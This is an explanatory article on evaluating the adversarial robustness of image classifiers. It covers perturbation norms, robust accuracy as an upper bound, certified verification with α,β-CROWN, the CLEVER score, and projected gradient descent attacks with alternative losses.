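# Bounding adversarial robustness from above: strong attacks, many test points and high-resolution images

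## Robust accuracy, perturbation budgets and images as points in space

Adversarial robustness is an image classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone slightly alters a picture to cause an error. A classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "container ship". Networks that label ordinary photographs very accurately can still have poor adversarial robustness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that barely visible changes made such networks mislabel pictures they had previously labelled correctly. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

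Nobody can compute robustness exactly for most networks, so evaluators attack the network instead. They search around each test image for a small change that produces a wrong label, then count the images for which they find none. Because the search can miss a change that exists, this count is an upper bound on robustness.

### An image as a list of numbers

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Written out in a fixed order, the values make one long list, and that list works like a set of coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room; a picture is a point in a space with far more dimensions. The number of pixel values is the ambient dimension,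 n:

n = height × width × 3

| Picture size | Ambient dimension n |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 |

CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, uses the smallest size. Classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, commonly take 224 × 224 inputs. Even a 400 × 400 image is small compared with a phone photo.

All possible pictures of a given size fill an n-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label, and an adversarial example lies close to the original picture but in a different region.

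### A panda and a gibbon

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then changed the value by 0.007 in that direction. After GoogLeNet's rescaling of its inputs, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered image looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

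The direction of a change affects accuracy much more than its size does. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still received the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Adding random noise to images is therefore a poor test of robustness, and evaluators need a directed search for changes that cause errors.

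### Norms and budgets

Write x for the image and δ for the list of changes, one for each pixel value, so that the altered image is x + δ. Comparing changes requires a single number for the size of δ. Mathematicians call such a number a norm, and two norms matter most here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to n dimensions:

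‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Suppose only three values change, by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.02. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.02 and an ℓ2 norm of √0.0009, or 0.03.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a norm that the evaluator must also state. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker shift every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a widely used public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets that budget for CIFAR-10, along with a separate ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and sets an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

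Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets permits changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half its full range, far more than 8/255. Both budgets are tiny compared with the whole cube. The squared ℓ2 distance between two random points in the cube averages n/6 (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). For CIFAR-10 that is 512, so two images of pure noise are typically between 22 and 23 apart.

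### Adversarial distance and robust accuracy

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier returns and y the correct one. The adversarial distance of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

The altered image must still be valid, with every value between 0 and 1. If the classifier already mislabels x, no change is needed and d(x) = 0.

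*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defined a similar measure called "pointwise robustness", which is the smallest distance at which the network's label changes from its original one, whether or not the original was correct. If an image keeps the same wrong label under all but large perturbations, its pointwise robustness is large but its adversarial distance is zero.

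Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose adversarial distance exceeds ε:

RA(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images)

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also write it with a strict inequality. The attacker may use the whole budget, so an image whose distance is exactly ε counts as a failure.

Five images with invented ℓ∞ distances show how this works.

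| Image | Adversarial distance | Robust at ε = 4/255? | Robust at ε = 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 0 (already mislabelled) | no | no |
| Cat | 2/255 | no | no |
| Ship | 5/255 | yes | no |
| Frog | 7/255 | yes | no |
| Dog | 12/255 | yes | yes |

Three of the five distances exceed 4/255, so robust accuracy at that budget is 60%. Only the dog's distance exceeds 8/255, so robust accuracy there is 20%. With a budget of zero, the attacker can't change the images, and the formula gives the accuracy on unaltered images, which researchers call clean accuracy. Here it is 80%. Raising the budget can never raise robust accuracy, because every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

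Real classifiers cover most of this range. Salvatore and colleagues tested an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and measured a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 has almost the same clean accuracy, 93.6%, but a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four robust classifiers on ImageNet. The best of them labelled 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and 62.3% under attack at 4/255. The 0% is exact for the images tested, since robust accuracy cannot go lower. The 75.28% and 62.3% are upper bounds, which a stronger attack could reduce.

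### The data manifold

Most of the cube consists of pictures nobody would ever take, and a point chosen at random looks like television static. The photographs a classifier will be given occupy a very thin part of the space. People usually picture that part as a sheet of paper hanging in a room.

A sheet of paper in a room sits in three-dimensional space, but locating a point on the sheet takes only two numbers, the distance across the page and the distance down it. That stays true if someone bends or crumples the sheet. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. The data manifold is the set of images that can occur in the task, pictured as a thin, lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all pixel arrays. Its intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the surface. For the sheet of paper, k = 2, while the surrounding room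 has n = 3 dimensions. For photographs of a dog, one direction might be the turn of its head and another the angle of the light, and moving along either one changes thousands of pixel values together.

A manifold can wind through many dimensions of the surrounding space and still have very few of its own. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, constructed a curve in a 100-dimensional space that twists too much to fit into any low-dimensional flat slice. A statistical method that looks for flat slices estimated the curve's dimension at 98. Its true dimension is one, because movement along it can only be forwards or backwards.

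The hypothesis that photographs form such a surface is controversial, as Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, but they repeat two observations in its favour. Every photograph has close neighbours that one can reach by small adjustments, for example to brightness or contrast, and pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture. A safer claim is that photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface rather than exactly on it.

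The number of neighbours within a radius r of an image grows roughly like r to the power k, so Pope and colleagues estimated k from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. They obtained 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where n is 150,528.

These figures are probably too low. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) note in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that distance-based methods tend to underestimate the true value. On artificial data with 70 dimensions, an established method that combines distances with angles gave 22.8, and their correction for differences in the data points' overall magnitude raised this to 66.7. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixel values, Pope and colleagues found 7 to 13 dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports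 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, using a method based on an image-generating network. So k is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, but all these estimates are well below n.

A test image lies on the manifold, but an attacker may move it in any direction in the ambient space, and most of those directions lead off the manifold. Adversarial distance is therefore measured through the ambient space, from a starting point on the manifold. The ambient dimension n is the number of independent directions open to the attacker, while the intrinsic dimension k relates to how many different starting points there are.

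### An average or a worst point

An evaluator may want to know how the classifier fares on a typical photograph. The relevant number is robust accuracy over the whole data distribution, the probability that a photograph drawn at random from those the classifier will meet has an adversarial distance above the budget:

RA(ε) = P[d(x) > ε]

The percentage from a set of test images estimates this probability in the way that an opinion poll estimates a vote.

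Or the evaluator may want to know how bad things can get. Then the number is the worst-point distance, the smallest adversarial distance found anywhere on the data manifold M:

d_worst = the smallest d(x) over all images x in M

Robust accuracy and the smallest adversarial distance can rank classifiers in opposite orders. At a budget of 4/255, the classifier in the five-image table has a robust accuracy of 60%. A second classifier with an adversarial distance of 3/255 for all five images would have a robust accuracy of 0%. But the smallest distance among the five images is 0 for the first classifier and 3/255 for the second. Bastani and colleagues describe a network with this kind of gap, which is robust on most inputs but occasionally fails severely.

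The right measure of robustness depends on who picks the image. A company that sorts customers' holiday photographs can reasonably care about the share that an attacker could get misclassified. Bastani and colleagues mention a login system based on face recognition. An intruder there may be able to try many photographs and use one that works, so the least robust image matters more than the average.

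If the worst-point distance exceeds ε, then robust accuracy at ε is 100%. The worst-point distance can be no larger than the adversarial distance of any single image, so one mislabelled photograph makes it zero. Every real classifier mentioned above mislabels some unaltered photographs, so the worst-point distance is informative only for a classifier that makes no such errors, or for a part of the manifold on which it makes none.

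The number of images an evaluator must test depends on which of these quantities is the target. Robust accuracy can be estimated from a random sample, whose size depends on the precision wanted and not on n or k. But a random sample can easily miss a small weak patch that determines the worst-point distance. To search the whole manifold, the evaluator needs test points close to every part of it, and the number required, called the covering number, can grow exponentially with k.

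## Why a successful attack bounds robustness from above

On the images tested, an attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is, but never less. This relies on an assumption about correct labels that fails when the budget is large.

### From one altered image to a percentage

Suppose an attack on a photograph x of a cat returns an altered image x + δ that the classifier labels "dog". Anyone can verify the result without knowing how the attack works, by checking that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, that ‖δ‖ is at most ε, and that the label is wrong. The adversarial distance d(x) is the size of the smallest valid change that causes a wrong label, so if δ passes these checks, d(x) is at most ‖δ‖. This proves that the photograph is not robust at ε.

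A failed attack does not by itself prove that a network is robust. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, distinguish exact attacks, which always find a successful change if one exists, from heuristic attacks, which may miss it. Evaluators of large networks use heuristic attacks. When one fails, either no change within the budget works or the attack missed one that does, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which. Many attacks follow the gradient, the list of rates at which an output of the network changes as each pixel value changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences presented at a 2018 conference and finds that seven gave a false impression of security because they relied on making gradients useless to attackers.

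Let a(x) be the size of the smallest successful change that the evaluator's attacks have found for image x. It is zero if the classifier already mislabels x, and infinite if every attack failed. Then

d(x) ≤ a(x)

The evaluator counts the images with a(x) > ε. Every truly robust image is in this count, because d(x) > ε implies a(x) > ε. The count may also include images with a weakness that the attacks missed. So, on the images tested,

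share with a(x) > ε ≥ share with d(x) > ε

The left side is the measured robust accuracy and the right side is the true one.

For the five invented images in the previous section, the true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 20%, because only the dog is still classified correctly under every allowed change. If an attack finds successful changes for the cat and the ship but misses the one for the frog, the evaluator reports 40%. A second attack that succeeds on the frog lowers the figure to 20%. Adding an attack cannot raise the figure, because the evaluator keeps the smallest change that any attack has found for each image.

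The inequality covers only the images tested. A figure for the whole data distribution also carries sampling error, which can go either way.

An evaluator can't tell from two upper bounds which of two classifiers is more robust. Bastani and colleagues took a network for handwritten digits and trained it further on adversarial examples from one attack algorithm. The new network looked more robust than the original under that algorithm, but not under a second, more accurate one. The extra training had made the first attack a worse test of the network, which loosened the bound from that attack.

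### The smallest distance found

For the worst-point distance, the evaluator attacks at points x₁, …, xₘ on the data manifold and reports the smallest successful change found at any of them:

d_worst ≤ min d(xᵢ) ≤ min a(xᵢ)

The first inequality holds because the tested points are only part of the manifold. The second holds because an attack may miss the smallest change at a point. Suppose the smallest change found is 5/255, on a photograph of a ship. A better attack on the same photograph might find 4/255, and a photograph nobody tested might have an adversarial distance of 1/255. The reported value may therefore be too large, but it cannot be too small.

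The two sources of error in the worst-point distance cannot cancel, because untested points and changes the attack misses both raise the estimate. Errors in robust accuracy can cancel, since an unusually difficult sample of images can lower the estimate while a weak attack raises it.

### An attack that changes nothing

An attack that returns every image unaltered succeeds only on the images that the classifier already mislabels, so the measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at every budget. This is still a valid upper bound, because the argument does not require a strong attack. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, the bound would be 94.78%, while the true robust accuracy on the same images is 0%.

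An upper bound is valid if the true value does not exceed it, and tight if the true value is close to it. Checking the successful changes guarantees that the bound is valid, but how tight it is depends on how well the attack searches. For the worst-point distance, the attack that changes nothing is even less useful. It gives zero if the classifier mislabels any test image, and no finite bound otherwise.

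A percentage alone therefore doesn't show how far below it the true value lies. To judge that, a reader needs to know how the evaluator attacked the classifier, or needs a lower bound.

### Whether the correct label survives the change

The definition of adversarial distance assumes that the altered image still deserves the original label, y. This is reasonable when the attacker can shift each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, but not at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so at that budget the attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey square. A classifier has to give that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. But a grey square made from a photograph of a cat no longer shows a cat, so giving it another label is hardly a mistake.

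*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identified three definitions of an adversarial example in the literature. We write x′ for the altered image and c(x) for the correct label of x.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The classifier changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer is wrong for the original image |
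| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong for the altered image |

Adversarial distance, with its fixed label y, follows the corrupted-instance definition. The pointwise robustness of Bastani and colleagues follows the prediction-change definition.

If the classifier labels the original image correctly, then f(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, then c(x′) = c(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue that both conditions approximately hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the definitions nearly agree in practice.

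The three definitions of robustness can give very different results at large budgets. A perfect classifier, which labels every possible image correctly, has no error region, so its robustness is infinite under the error-region definition. But an attacker with a large enough budget can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier will correctly change its answer. Under the other two definitions, this change counts as a successful attack.

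The opposite can also happen, with a classifier rated as robust because it ignores a change that matters. Diochnos and colleagues studied a toy problem in which each input is a row of on/off switches, and the correct answer is "yes" when every switch on a certain list is on. Suppose the true list has 2 switches but the classifier has learned a list of 100. In a random input about 50 of those 100 are off, so changing the classifier's answer from "no" to "yes" takes about 50 flips on average. By the prediction-change definition the classifier is very robust. But it takes at most two flips to turn on both switches on the true list, which makes the correct answer "yes", and the classifier will almost certainly still answer "no".

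Image classifiers can fail in the same way. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) constructed small perturbations that changed the class human labellers gave an image but not the class the network gave it. Some of the networks were provably robust to perturbations of that size, which guaranteed that they would keep their original answer even though it had become wrong.

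A successful attack always proves a failure in the corrupted-instance sense, but it proves one in the error-region sense only if the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. If the correct label changes, the evaluator may count a correct answer as a failure, and the measured robustness can fall below the classifier's error-region robustness. The measurement is therefore an upper bound on error-region robustness only at budgets too small to change what the image shows. Bastani and colleagues disregarded any change above 20/255 because they wanted perturbations that would not affect how a person labels the image.

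### Why exact distances are hard to compute

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so on any image it is either on or off. If every unit stays in its current state, the network is a linear function, and the standard method of linear programming quickly finds the smallest successful change in the ℓ∞ norm. The more accurate algorithm of Bastani and colleagues does this for the pattern of on and off units that the original image produces. But the nearest adversarial example may belong to a different pattern, and a network with only 100 ReLU units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

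Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer, and here the proof is the adversarial example itself. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no one knows a fast method that solves every case of any of them. The theorem holds because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so finding a change that flips its label can be as hard as finding inputs that make a complicated formula true.

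Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. One altered image is enough to show that a classifier is vulnerable, but a proof of robustness has to rule out every allowed change, and computer scientists do not expect a short proof to exist in every case. These worst-case results rely on networks built to encode difficult formulas, and the networks people train in practice may be easier to analyse.

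On small networks, the exact adversarial distance can be computed and used to measure how much attacks overestimate it. Marro and Lombardi trained networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and chose about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they tried six attacks and random noise, and kept the smallest successful change in the ℓ∞ norm. They then computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, a program that searches the on/off patterns systematically. The attacks' distances were too large by 4.09% on average for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10.

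That error is very small, which is good evidence that a varied set of attacks can come close to the exact answer. But the networks were much weaker than modern ones. The CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training labelled only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out about 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples because MIPVerify did not reach an exact answer for them. The attacks may have done worst on those examples. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, which makes it hard to repeat on a large network.

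### Certified lower bounds

A verifier is a program that tries to prove an image robust. The margin is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so the classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. If the verifier proves that the margin stays positive under every change to the image of size up to r, r is a certified lower bound on the adversarial distance.

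Finding the exact minimum of the margin is the same hard problem again, so verifiers compute a lower bound on the minimum instead. The usual method is bound propagation, which replaces the bent graph of each ReLU unit with straight lines that lie above or below it. This yields a linear function that never exceeds the margin and whose minimum over the permitted changes is easy to calculate. If that minimum is positive, the image is certified; otherwise, its robustness is still undetermined.

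As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, the verifier α,β-CROWN then splits the set of permitted changes into smaller pieces, where the straight lines fit more closely, and tries again on each piece. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. α,β-CROWN won the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

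A tiny example shows why splitting helps. Suppose two ReLU units receive the same number z, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. One unit's output adds to the margin and the other's subtracts from it:

margin = 0.3 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z)

The two outputs cancel, so the margin is always 0.3 and the image is robust. But bound propagation treats each unit separately. It can replace the first ReLU(z) with the line z/2, which lies below it, and the second with the line (z + 1)/2, which lies above it. The bound is then 0.3 + z/2 − (z + 1)/2 = −0.2, so the verifier can't certify the image. The verifier can instead split the range at zero. Both units output 0 when z is below zero and z when it is above, so lines fit them exactly on each half. The bound becomes 0.3, and the verifier certifies the image.

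A loose verifier therefore makes the opposite error to a weak attack. It undercounts robust images, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out. Together, the two methods enclose the true value:

share certified ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survives attack

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, computed upper and lower bounds on robustness for fourteen small networks, using ℓ2 budgets. Their upper bound came from projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the network's error while staying within the budget. They compared their own verifier with several others, including α-CROWN, which uses bound propagation without splitting, and β-CROWN, which adds splitting. The table shows results for four of the networks.

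| Network and images | Certified by α-CROWN | Certified by β-CROWN | Certified by the new verifier, with splitting | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 0% | 16.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST | 0% | 2.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 6% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

For ConvSmall the two bounds are equal, so its robust accuracy on the tested images is exactly 84.5%. For CNN-A-Adv, robust accuracy is between 49% and 63.5%, and the gap alone doesn't show whether the attack missed weaknesses or the verifier failed to certify robust images. Across all fourteen networks the gap ranged from 0 to 14.5 percentage points. It was at most 2 points for the nine networks that limit how quickly outputs can change with the input.

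The new verifier showed that the attack's figure for ConvLarge was at most 2 points too high. With only the older verifier, β-CROWN, the gap would have been 66.5 points. Nearly all of that gap came from β-CROWN, but a reader could have suspected that the attack had missed most of the weaknesses.

The older verifiers have trouble partly because they enclose the possible values at each layer in a box, even when those values fill a ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 55. The verifier has to allow for those corners, although the attacker can't reach them. Chiu and colleagues keep more of the original shape, but their method needs more computation per step.

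A certificate also applies only to the network as the verifier represents it. For example, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with planted backdoors for which β-CROWN wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97%.

### CLEVER, an estimated lower bound

In 2018, verifiers could not handle ImageNet networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a score that can be computed for them. The score is based on a theorem about how quickly the margin can shrink.

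For each wrong label j, let gⱼ(x) be the score of the correct label minus the score of label j. Let Lⱼ be the fastest rate at which gⱼ can change per unit of distance anywhere within a radius R of the image. Mathematicians call this a local Lipschitz constant. If gⱼ starts at 6 and can fall by at most 20 per unit of distance, an attacker must move the image by at least 6/20 = 0.3 to bring it to zero. Applying this to every wrong label gives

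d(x) ≥ the smallest value of gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ, or R if that is less

This is a genuine lower bound if Lⱼ is correct. The constant equals the largest size that the gradient of gⱼ reaches anywhere within the radius. For ℓ2 distances one measures the gradient with the ℓ2 norm, and for ℓ∞ distances one adds up the absolute values of its entries. The difficulty is finding the maximum, since nobody can search a ball in 150,528 dimensions exhaustively. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

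1. Choose 1,024 random points within the radius and compute the size of the gradient at each.
2. Keep only the largest of these values.
3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a curve to the maxima and read off the highest value they could possibly reach.
5. Divide gⱼ(x) by that value.

The fourth step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. One of its main theorems is that the maximum of a large random sample, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution. One of them, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. The probability that a maximum is at most t is

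G(t) = exp(−((a − t)/b)ᶜ) for t < a, and 1 for t ≥ a

Weng and colleagues choose the values of a, b and c under which the observed maxima are most probable, and use the fitted endpoint a as the estimate of Lⱼ. In a statistical test, the maxima were compatible with the reverse Weibull shape for nearly all the images they tried. This supports the choice of curve but does not establish that the fitted endpoint is the true maximum.

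If the gradient is very steep in a small region that the random points miss, the estimate of Lⱼ is too low and the score is too high. The score may then exceed the true adversarial distance, which a certified lower bound never does. Goodfellow (2018) draws this distinction between an estimated bound and an actual bound in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

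An attack that succeeds with a change smaller than the CLEVER score proves that the score is not a lower bound. Weng and colleagues ran a strong ℓ2 attack on ImageNet images and found that the score was too high for up to 4% of images on two networks and up to 25% on a third, Inception-v3. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) made the same comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*. For ℓ2 distances, the score was shown to be too high for 14% to 17% of images, depending on the network. For ℓ∞ distances, it was too high for 54% of images on a network trained with random noise and other image alterations. Siedel and colleagues suggest that such training makes the network behave well at random points, which are the kind of points CLEVER samples.

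The real error rates may be higher, because a score can lie above the true adversarial distance but below the distance that the attack found, and the comparison can't detect that. For the ordinary network in the ℓ2 test, increasing the sampling from 5 batches of 5 points to the full 500 batches of 1,024 reduced the error rate from 37% to 15%, but increased the computing time from about 15 minutes to more than 18 hours.

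Goodfellow's objection concerned gradient masking, in which some feature of a network makes its gradients useless. For example, an ordinary, vulnerable network could be given a first layer that rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network would behave almost as before and remain just as vulnerable. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. The theorem behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theorem's conditions and causes the same failure. Goodfellow added that rounding inside a computer can produce similar effects by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

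Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know whether it contains a rounding layer. Because such a layer hardly changes the image, the designers can compute the gradient as if the layer left the image unchanged. The researchers tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking layers, one that reduced the colour depth from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. The scores fell, for example from 0.142 without a masking layer to 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression, whereas they would have risen sharply if masking had fooled the method.

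The reply addresses masking that the user knows about, but not masking that nobody has noticed, which was Goodfellow's more serious concern. The correction also doesn't turn a sampled maximum into a proven one. The errors that Siedel and colleagues found arose without any deliberate masking. CLEVER can roughly indicate where a stronger attack might succeed, but it can't replace a certified lower bound.

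### One classifier or every classifier

Some theorems also give upper bounds on robustness, but for every possible classifier. Diochnos and colleagues proved one for inputs that are random strings of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such strings, an attacker can reach an error by flipping about 1.17√n bits on average, or 117 bits when n is 10,000. The result depends on how the inputs are distributed, and Diochnos and colleagues note that it does not apply to the distributions that produce images.

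A successful attack proves that a network fails on a given image without any assumption about the data distribution, but the result applies only to that network. After retraining, the evaluator must attack the new network too. A robust accuracy of 0% for an undefended network therefore does not limit the robust accuracy that defended networks can achieve.

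## What makes an attack strong enough

Most attacks on image classifiers use a fixed budget ε, set by the evaluator, and search for any change of that size or less that produces a wrong label. The most common is projected gradient descent (PGD). According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the researchers who popularised the term "robust accuracy" defined it as accuracy under PGD. That definition makes the figure depend on one attack, and accuracy under PGD can be much higher than true robust accuracy.

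### Projected gradient descent

A network gives each class a score, z. The softmax function turns the scores for K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The attack also needs a loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label. PGD tries to raise the loss as follows:

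1. Start with no change, or with a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest change that doesn't. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2, until the allotted steps run out.

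For an ℓ∞ budget, steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

new δ = P(δ + α × sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and P is the projection. P clips each entry of the change to the range from −ε to ε, then clips the resulting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer.

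Take an image with only two pixel values, x = (0.6, 0.5), and a linear classifier that answers "cat" when

m = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image shows a cat, and m is 0.2. Raising the loss means lowering m, so the first value should fall and the second should rise, and the signs are (−1, +1). Let ε be 0.08 and α be 0.05. The first step gives δ = (−0.05, 0.05), which is within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. The altered image is (0.55, 0.55) and m is 0.05, still "cat". The second step gives (−0.10, 0.10), which the projection cuts back to (−0.08, 0.08). Now the image is (0.52, 0.58), m is −0.04, and the classifier answers "dog".

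The gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same everywhere, so PGD cannot get stuck before it reaches the highest loss within the budget. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss and the network still classifies the image correctly, even though there is an adversarial example elsewhere within the budget.

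### Restarts, losses, targets and step sizes

The simplest remedy is to run PGD again from other random starting points and keep any successful attack. This gains little on robust networks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) compared runs with and without restarts on seven networks for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

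The choice of loss can matter much more. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is

(1 − p_y) × (∇z_other − ∇z_y)

If the scores are 2 and 0, then p_y is about 0.88 and the first factor is 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every label the same, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the first factor falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but it has no direction to follow when the gradient is exactly zero.

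Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack much more successful.

One alternative loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is the margin with its sign reversed. It avoids the softmax but still grows and shrinks with the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" is another word for the scores):

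DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. DLR is positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

An attack can also aim at a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat may push it towards "dog" and fail, even though an attack aimed at "frog" would have succeeded. Targeted runs try the most promising wrong classes one at a time, and the attack succeeds if any run does. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) found that an untargeted attack on a robust CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 28.6% of 1,000 images, and that adding targeted runs raised this to 32.2%.

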